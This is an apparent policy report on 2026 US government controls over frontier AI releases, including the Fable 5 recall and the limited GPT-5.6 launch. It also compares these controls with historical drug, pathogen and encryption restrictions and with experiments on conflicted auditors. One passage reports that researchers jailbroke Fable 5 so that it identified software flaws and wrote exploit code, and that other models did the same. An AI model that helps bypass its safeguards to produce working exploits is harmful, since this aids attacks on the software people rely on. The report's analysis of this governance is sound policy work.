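President Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for an executive order on AI on May 21 because he thought the draft might get in the way of America's lead over China, O'Brien reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). That draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. The version Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR.

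Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials develop a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public might wait longer, although news reports often described the process as a review before public release.

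The test covers only hacking, so a model dangerous mainly in biology could fall outside it. The order also states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have required licences anyway without relying on a new or existing law, and the order relied on none. Ten days later, the Commerce Department tried using an existing law.

### Eighteen days offline

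Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners on June 9. At 5:21pm on Friday, June 12, it received a letter from the US Department of Commerce, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

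Commerce was using export controls, which limit what companies may send or reveal to foreigners. It has also applied these rules to encryption. In an "is informed" letter, Commerce privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security noted that Commerce had often sent such letters about chip shipments to China. Other departments normally review licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026).

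The letter cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes several ways this was new. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as a controlled technology. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The letter also applied a rule about particular countries' military intelligence services to all foreigners.

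Commerce could reply that foreign users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program isn't an export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which makes it less likely that a court will rule on the theory.

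### What Anthropic changed to get its models back

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and that all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that result. Kessler told Congress that the government makes its own assessments of such risks, but without a published one, outsiders can't tell who was right about how serious the problem was.

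Commerce lifted the controls in two stages. On June 26 it exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The version with fewer safeguards came back first because its users had been vetted. For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

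Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It would report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a scale for jailbreak severity. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave users abilities they couldn't get from existing tools, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use or was easy to find. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. It is not clear which promises, if any, were conditions of the models' return.

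The recall shows that the government can withdraw a hosted model from everyone within hours if the developer obeys. It is much weaker evidence that doing so made anyone safer. One of the eight models that reproduced the exploit was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and a letter to Anthropic did not restrict Kimi. Defenders in Project Glasswing lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. Nobody can tell from 18 days how many attacks would have happened without the recall, or from one decision how often officials would recall a harmless model or miss a dangerous one.

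### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and expected it might have to stagger the launch. It did not expect the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to about 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the request came from two White House offices, one responsible for science and technology policy and the other for national cybersecurity. The limited release began on June 26. OpenAI said it would keep testing the model during this preview, and that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". It released the model publicly on July 9.

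No legal order required these limits, and Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI had to change its list of first customers and its launch date, but not the model.

A company might agree to such a request because refusing looks worse. OpenAI's public launch came 13 days after the preview began, while Anthropic's models were offline for 18 days. If only lost days mattered, accepting the delay would have made sense if OpenAI expected at least a 72% chance of a similar recall if it refused (13 ÷ 18). But a recall probably does more damage per day, because customers have already built products on the model. On June 26, OpenAI also couldn't know that Anthropic's recall would last only 18 days. Cooperating did not rule out a recall, since by Anthropic's account the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards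 in the weeks before its launch.

The June order gave officials until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. On August 4, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia went to Washington to review a draft, but the White House had no plans to publish it (Forlini, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules".

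In October the framework was still secret. Conner (2026) asked in a Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions*, which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters because the UK's AI Security Institute has produced some of the best independent tests of American models. If the framework keeps new models from the institute, the public will know less about them.

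### Whether this is licensing

Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and argued this more fully in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Conner argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the president set the standards for a model, choose who gets it early and decide when the public gets it. Conner's think tank is on the left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes a preapproval regime that is voluntary in name only.

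When Trump signed the order, the White House denied that it was overseeing all new models, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. But Anthropic needed a licence to serve foreigners, and OpenAI waited for approval that no law required. Kessler also told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they skip the voluntary process. "De facto licensing" seems a fair description of the system in June and July. It is harder to say how the system has worked since August, because outsiders can't read the rules.

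The arrangement also lacks protections that make ordinary licensing tolerable. A drug company knows what evidence the regulator wants and can challenge a refusal, but Anthropic wrote that Commerce's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

### The state as gatekeeper

A government has some advantages over a company in deciding who gets a dangerous model. Officials answer to voters, at least indirectly, and their pay doesn't depend on a launch. They can use classified intelligence about what foreign hackers are trying to do. They can also bind every developer at once, so no company loses customers by being the only one to wait. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that in the past two years the top three developers have all weakened or sidestepped safety promises, with no outside standard to stop them.

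The June recall made poor use of the government's power to bind every company, because it applied only to Anthropic while its rivals kept selling. Anthropic was also fighting the administration over military uses of its models, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that the recall was meant to hurt the company. The limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 count against the simplest version of that theory, but OpenAI got meetings and a request, whereas Anthropic was given 90 minutes. The difference may reflect favouritism, or just that Fable 5 was already on sale.

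Secrecy makes such suspicions hard to confirm or rule out. Conner points out that officials could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a model and deny it to the other party's, or hold back a model that competes with one from a company in which the president's family has invested. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

Even honest officials with good intelligence can't judge a model well if they have too few people to test it. A former technology adviser to the Biden administration complained that the government had not hired the experts it needed and was running an "almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported.

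### Should the evaluator be able to block a release?

OpenAI and Anthropic both published plans for federal law in the days before the recall. OpenAI's plan, from June 2, would require the government's testing centre to evaluate frontier models before release. But the centre could not block a launch, and if it missed a deadline the developer could go ahead, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's plan, from June 10, would let the government block or delay a dangerous release. According to Quartz, it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

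| | Anthropic's plan | OpenAI's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer, with an independent evaluator reviewing the results | The government's testing centre |
| Can the government stop a release? | Yes | Not through the evaluation |
| What makes companies comply | Fines tied to global revenue | Mainly liability for severe harm |
| State AI laws | Stay unless Congress passes something at least as strict | Federal law replaces them |

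OpenAI's version limits the damage an incompetent or vindictive official can do, and a bad test result could still embarrass a company or be used against it in court. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, which limits how much liability can deter it from risking a disaster. Anthropic's plan gives the government more power, so its results depend more on who holds that power. Two days after publishing the plan, Anthropic saw blocking carried out without the "transparent, fair, clear" process it wanted. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that rivals would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own position.

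Either approach needs enough testers. Suppose five developers each launch a major model every 110 days, so one arrives every 22 days. A centre with one team that takes 30 days per model could test only about 73%. Under a deadline like OpenAI's, the other 27% would launch without a finished evaluation. If no model could launch until the centre had tested it, the queue would grow by about four models a year. A second team would fix both problems. Anthropic's plan would spread the work among independent evaluators, but Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks the government will have to do the testing at first because a private market doesn't exist yet.

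### Who the government's testers answer to

The Commerce Department's testing centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, who head the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had made the move necessary.

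By November, the administration had asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre had no permanent leader. One director lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it had stopped publishing its research.

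Some people think that being closer to the White House could bring the centre more influence and money. This is plausible, since a company's safety staff benefit in the same way from sitting near the product team. But the White House wants American companies to stay ahead of China, so it may not welcome a finding that delays an American model. It could also welcome a bad finding about a company it dislikes. A tester who answers to the people making the release decision is therefore exposed to pressure both to play down problems and to exaggerate them.

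The protections that work inside a company would help here too. Congress could give the director a fixed term, require a good reason for dismissal and guarantee the centre's budget. The testers could still work alongside White House staff, as long as those staff didn't control their careers. Publishing test results, with dangerous details removed, would be easier than any of these changes. Anthropic says the centre's researchers found Fable 5's safeguards "extraordinarily strong", both before and after the new classifier. If the centre had published that finding itself in June, Commerce would have had to explain why it still wanted the model offline.

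## Evidence from restricted drugs, pathogens and encryption

The June 2026 limits on AI models lasted only weeks, too short to measure their effects. For years, the US government has restricted other dangerous goods and knowledge, including the ingredients of illegal drugs, germs that could be used as weapons, and encryption software. How far these cases apply to AI depends on how easily people can copy the restricted thing, how many suppliers there are, whether anyone can see how it is used, and how quickly users find a substitute.

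### The ingredients of methamphetamine

Methamphetamine, an addictive stimulant, is fairly simple to make from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, two drugs found in cold medicines. Making these ingredients (precursors) takes a complex industrial process that illegal laboratories can't run, so a government can try to cut off the supply. From May to December 1995, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) seized more than 25 metric tons of precursors from three chemical companies, the Department of Justice reported.

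*The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the effect was large but brief. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. Property and violent crime didn't fall substantially. The price returned to normal within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within 18 months.

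If hospital admissions halved at once and then recovered steadily over 18 months, the action would have prevented about as many admissions as normally occur in four and a half months. That is a real benefit, but a government that wanted a lasting reduction would have had to keep finding and closing new suppliers.

Illegal drug makers switched to forms of the ingredients that the law didn't cover. A 1988 law covered bulk powder but not tablets. When the DEA began tracking ephedrine sales more closely, illegal laboratories turned to pseudoephedrine tablets, whose makers didn't have to record their customers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Drug Makers Buying Up Sinus Pills From Stores*. A 1996 law then tightened the rules for these tablets but exempted blister packs.

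From 2004 to 2006, 35 states put cold medicines behind the counter, limited how much each customer could buy, or required identification. The states acted at different times, so *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) could compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet. This comparison is better evidence of cause than the 1995 study, which relied mostly on changes over time. The laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. But the researchers found no change in consumption, probably because users bought methamphetamine made elsewhere. Imports from Mexico rose around the same time.

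Closing laboratories was still worthwhile because they produce toxic waste. But the suppliers who replace small local producers may be worse. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, a study of similar limits in the Czech Republic, found more involvement by organised crime and no clear fall in poisonings.

A new restriction on a precursor such as ephedrine affects even people who were already making the drug, because they use up their supply and have to buy more. This gives drug authorities an advantage over anyone trying to restrict AI models, since someone who has a copy of a model's weights never needs another. Advanced computer chips are more like ephedrine than models are, because they also come from a few large factories.

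### Registering pathogens and the people who handle them

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a company that supplied microbes to laboratories. He used a false letterhead to pass his home off as a laboratory, and the company shipped the vials. Staff became suspicious only when he phoned to complain that they hadn't arrived. Police found them unopened in the glove compartment of his car. No law prohibited him from having them, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

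Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, traces the US Select Agent Program back to this case. Rules that took effect in 1997 made laboratories register before they sent or received certain dangerous germs and toxins, called select agents. A laboratory that already had anthrax didn't have to register unless it sent or received select agents. After someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001, the FBI asked for a list of laboratories that held the bacterium, but the list it got was probably incomplete. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended the rules to possession and use.

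A laboratory now registers with the government and submits the name and fingerprints of everyone who needs access. Federal officials check whether each person is in a prohibited category, such as fugitives, people convicted of serious crimes, and nationals of countries that the US says support terrorism. The Federal Select Agent Program inspects laboratories and approves transfers between them. Its *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins* calls for a written policy and internal audits of stored material, and inspectors can open sealed containers to count the vials. Since about 2012, the most dangerous agents have required extra barriers and continuing checks on staff.

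The Federal Select Agent Program reported that in 2024 it had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 people with active clearances, and that it denied access to 18. It carried out 196 inspections. Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses. They recovered one of the missing items and traced the other eight to record-keeping errors. An earlier review of reports from 2004 to 2010 also found no thefts and only one confirmed loss in 3,412 transfers.

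These are good numbers, but laboratories can report only the thefts they notice. Bacteria grow, so a worker can take a few drops and replace them. Security reviewers at the Army's main biodefence laboratory warned in 2002 that this made small thefts very hard to detect, according to ProPublica's *Secret Reports*. Counting vials is a much better way to detect the theft of a whole vial.

Restricting access to a pathogen also does less when people can get it from nature. Morse notes that someone with microbiological training can isolate many select agents from the environment. The argument for control is strongest for smallpox, which no longer circulates, but synthetic DNA may weaken control even there. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 legal review, criticizes the select agent program for covering synthetic DNA only when it makes up a whole genome.

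### What the rules cost researchers

In 2010, Dias and colleagues tried to measure how the laws affected research. They counted the papers published per million dollars of US funding before and after 2002, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the program, for comparison. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) gives the figures.

| Subject of research | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
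|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues estimated that the cost per paper rose two- to fivefold for select agents. But *Klebsiella* papers also became more expensive, even though the select-agent rules don't cover that bacterium. Dividing by the increase for *Klebsiella* leaves a rise of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. Even these figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Morse points out that the study didn't account for the type of research or the cost of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. Biodefence funding also surged after 2001, and fields that suddenly receive a lot of money often spend some of it on buildings and equipment before they publish much.

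The laws didn't stop the research. The number of papers rose, new scientists joined the field, and work spread to more institutions, though many of the newcomers soon left. In a later survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that these agents should be regulated. Vetted access to an AI model should burden users much less, since they don't need sealed rooms or vial counts, but they could still lose time to paperwork, and foreign collaborators could still have trouble getting access.

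### The anthrax letters

The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army laboratory, sent them, and that the spores descended from a batch he had created and looked after. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

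If the department is right, the attacker was someone the restrictions were meant to admit. Ivins had a legitimate purpose, the right training and an employer that needed his work. CBS News' *Panel* reports that an expert panel found he had a long psychiatric history that should have disqualified him. He had left this history off medical forms but had given background investigators the name of a psychiatrist, whom they never interviewed. In his last months at the laboratory, many colleagues saw him deteriorate and didn't report it. The Army granted him a security clearance in 2004, three years after the letters, and he kept his access to the anthrax strain until November 2007.

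Better investigators might have excluded Ivins, and the case predates most of the current rules. But the federal check for prohibited categories might well have missed him, because seeing a psychiatrist isn't one of them. And some people develop a motive only after they pass. Suppose vetting is so good that only one approved person in 10,000 ever turns malicious. A group of 8,902 would still have about a 59% chance of containing at least one such person. For the 13,171 people who held approval at the end of 2012, the chance would be 73%. Approving fewer people reduces the risk but leaves fewer to work on vaccines.

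A developer's logs give it an advantage over the Army laboratory, which couldn't tell from its records whether someone had taken a few drops from a flask. But the logs are little use if the people who read them stay silent about what they see, as many of Ivins's colleagues did.

### Weak encryption for export

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption, partly so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages. American companies therefore sold products with strong encryption at home and weak, "export-grade" encryption abroad.

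The main difference was the length of the key. An export-grade key was typically 40 bits long, which allows about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possibilities. A computer that tries a billion keys a second would get through all of them in 18 minutes, but would need about 2.3 years for a 56-bit key. Companies could sell 128-bit keys freely in the United States, and the same computer would need about 10²² years to try every possibility for one of those, far longer than the age of the universe.

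Foreign companies filled the gap. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) reports 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption, and the foreign products were on average comparable in quality to American ones. Brokat, a German company, began by selling banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and took half of Europe's internet-banking market within about four years.

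Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey. A count of products doesn't show how many people used them, or how many would have existed anyway as the internet grew. A 1996 government study found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products were less secure than their labels suggested. The controls may therefore have kept many ordinary users on weak encryption for several years, while a careful criminal could already buy or download something better. The public can't judge how much the intelligence agencies gained from the controls.

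The government relaxed its export controls in stages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In late 1996 it moved non-military encryption from the weapons export rules to the Commerce Department's rules. In 1998 it lifted controls on 56-bit products. Certain trusted customers, including banks, health organisations and online merchants, could then buy products of 128 bits or more, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000). In January 2000 new rules allowed exports of encryption of any strength to most customers after a technical review.

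Many websites still supported weak export-grade encryption 15 years after the government dropped the export rule, so that old browsers would work. In 2015 researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which someone who could intercept a connection tricked modern software into using the old weak keys and then broke them. American users were vulnerable too.

Public models with safeguards are also weaker editions. A developer can update a hosted model, so an outdated safeguard needn't last 15 years, but software that the model wrote or refused to fix could last that long.

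### How AI models compare

An AI model can resemble any of the three, depending on where its weights are.

| | Drug precursors | Select agents | Encryption | Hosted AI model | Published or stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of copying | Hard without a chemical plant | Easy for a trained person with a sample | Trivial | Partial, through distillation | Trivial |
| Number of suppliers | Few manufacturers, many shops | Registered laboratories, and nature for many agents | Hundreds of products in dozens of countries | A few leading developers | Anyone with a copy |
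| Visibility of use | Low until police find a laboratory | Moderate, but small thefts are hard to see | Very low | High, if the developer keeps and reads logs | Very low |
| Speed of substitution | Price recovered in four months | Fast for agents found in nature, very slow for smallpox | Substitutes were already on sale | Months | No substitute needed |

A hosted model looks easier to control than encryption was. Anthropic could switch off its models for everyone within hours in June 2026, whereas in the 1990s a programmer abroad could write strong encryption software from published mathematics.

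The main weakness of restricting access is that people can switch to substitutes. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones in hacking ability by roughly four to seven months, which is about as long as the price of methamphetamine took to recover, or slightly longer. Drug makers only had to find another source of the same ingredient, whereas AI developers have to build a new model, which takes more skill and money. But a published model can't run out, as a drug maker's new source could.

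### When restriction held

Restrictions worked best when a few suppliers controlled something that users couldn't make or replace, and when the authorities could act against all of those suppliers. The 1995 action met these conditions for a few months. Smallpox meets them better than anthrax, which people can isolate from nature. The encryption controls did not meet them because they applied only to American companies and left hundreds of foreign products on the market. An AI company that restricts its own model has even less control over other suppliers than the US government had then, since it can't restrict its American competitors either.

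Rules also had to cover close substitutes. Drug makers could exploit each gap in the precursor laws, and Midgette and Reuter (2024) describe a wide range of substitute ingredients as one reason synthetic drugs are still hard to control. An AI rule that names a particular model, or covers only hacking, would likewise encourage people to switch to something it doesn't cover.

None of the restricted items in these cases improved as fast as AI does. Ephedrine didn't become stronger between 1995 and 1996, and the plague bacteria Harris ordered weren't getting cheaper every month. A restriction that delays today's model by six months may therefore do little about next year's, even if it works as intended. Researchers also can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe from these precedents. Hospital admissions were frequent enough for them to measure a 50% fall, but biological attacks are so rare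 that they would expect years without one whether or not the controls work.

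## Experiments on auditors and advisers with conflicts of interest

Structural separation assumes that people judge differently when their income depends on the answer. Researchers have tested this outside AI by giving randomly chosen people a conflict of interest, or by removing an existing one. Because the choice is random, a difference between their judgements and those of the people not chosen is good evidence that the conflict caused it. The most useful test took place among polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

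### How plants in Gujarat bought clean reports

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have needed a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the scheme's safeguards as strong on paper. No auditor could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

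Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were apparently skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues sent engineers from independent colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 7% of plants as above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, probably because a very low reading would have looked more suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the limits, when about 56% actually were.

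### What happened when plants stopped choosing

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half kept hiring their own auditors and the rest followed new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
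- Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Assuming auditors never reported a legal reading as illegal, about 34% of reports of compliance were false under the old rules and 8% under the new ones. Among audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant that hadn't chosen it. The new rules therefore changed how firms behaved, and didn't just attract more honest ones.

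About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator punished violations, which gave plants slightly over the limit little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in over 70% of cases when pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

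The fall in pollution is less certain than the fall in false reports. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and capping their readings reduces it by a third to nearly a half. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

### Four changes at once

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from removing the financial tie, because every plant in the reformed group got all four changes. Testing every combination of the changes would take 16 groups, with only about 30 plants in each.

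The parts also depend on one another. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take a higher fee without doing more work. Checks would be less effective if plants still chose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would still win business. And if the regulator assigned auditors but underpaid them, they couldn't afford to take the measurements.

Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect. This evidence is weaker than the main result because something else could have changed at the same time. So copying only one part of the reform, such as the pooled fund that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for AI supervisors, may not reduce false reports by 80%.

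### Telling people about the conflict

A cheaper remedy is to leave the conflict in place and disclose it. Researchers have studied disclosure more than any other remedy, at least for conflicts of interest within science, where a 2025 review by Graham and others found few evaluations of other remedies.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested the disclosure of conflicts of interest with 147 students and six jars of coins. An "estimator" saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, guessed its value, and earned up to $5 for a close guess. An "adviser" examined the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggestion for the estimator. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value, up to $5.50. In one group with this conflict, a note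 in large type below the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser was paid.

| | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average error in the guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

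Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers push harder when they expect the listener to discount what they say, and feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Estimators seemed to discount the advice more, but by less than $2.50, while the advice rose by $4.

The harm to estimators is harder to interpret because even advisers without a conflict guessed too low, which sometimes made inflated advice closer to the truth. The average guess in the disclosed group almost matched the jars' true average of $18.16, although individual guesses were further off.

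Cain's dissertation describes a better test, in which 261 people estimated the prices of four houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,000, and those who had to disclose it by hand suggested $255,000. A later replication again found that disclosure made advice more biased, but found little or no effect on the people who received it. So the evidence that disclosure can make advice more biased is stronger than the evidence that it harms the people being advised.

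Another of Cain's experiments suggests why warnings do so little. In it, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some were told that the figure came from someone trying to push their estimate up or down. The figure still strongly influenced their estimates, and the warnings made no significant difference. A reassuring safety score from an AI evaluator with a conflict of interest might be just as hard to ignore.

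### When disclosure helped

The estimators in the coin experiment couldn't refuse to take part or punish a bad adviser. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, Church and Kuang (2009) gave 101 pairs of students more realistic choices. An investor had to predict a hidden number between 1 and 100 and could decline to bet on the prediction. The adviser knew the number was between 26 and 50, so an honest suggestion was 38. But the adviser earned more if the investor bet and predicted a high number. In some groups, the investor could also pay to have a bad adviser fined.

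With neither disclosure nor fines, advisers' suggestions were off by 20 on average. Fines alone made no difference. Disclosure alone reduced the average error to 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the two together reduced it to 10. Only 15% of investors who knew about the conflict chose to use the fine. An adviser who raised the prediction by 20 gained 8 points, while a 15% chance of a 25-point fine cost 3.75 points on average. Advisers were therefore more careful than the money alone justified, perhaps because they overestimated the risk.

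The fines worked, but the conditions were favourable because the experimenters knew the right answer and could always identify bad advice. Church and Kuang acknowledge that a real adviser can often blame bad luck.

Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could reduce or increase advisers' bias, depending on whether they thought the norm was to put clients or themselves first. But Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, concluded from a coin-jar experiment that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse even when advisers have reputations to protect.

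### Bias that auditors don't notice

Some of Gujarat's auditors must have known that they were making up numbers. But *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that professionals are often unaware of how much a conflict of interest has compromised them.

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five difficult cases that accounting rules didn't settle. Some auditors read that the company in the case had hired them, and others read that an outside investor had hired them. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the second group. The two groups' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount.

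A gap of eight percentage points is modest, but it came from a few words about an imaginary client. These auditors also had reason to be careful. They had recently joined from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after the Enron scandal, and the title of the consent form showed that the study was about bias.

A second experiment used 112 members of the public, in groups of four. Each group had a buyer and a seller of a fictional company, and an agent for each. After advising their side, the agents privately told the experimenter what they thought the company was worth. They earned a bonus if they came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. Sellers' agents said $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents $9.8 million. Agents on a fixed fee were biased too, although they had nothing to gain from it. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations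 by about $0.1 million, but their valuations averaged $4.2 million below the experts'.

Moore and colleagues found no significant difference between the pay schemes. This is weak evidence that pay doesn't matter, because each combination of role and pay had only about nine agents. The result still suggests a fixed fee may not be enough if auditors feel they work for the company. But the agents had just spent time helping one side, so they were more like consultants who later audit a client than auditors new to the client.

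### Who should appoint an AI company's auditor

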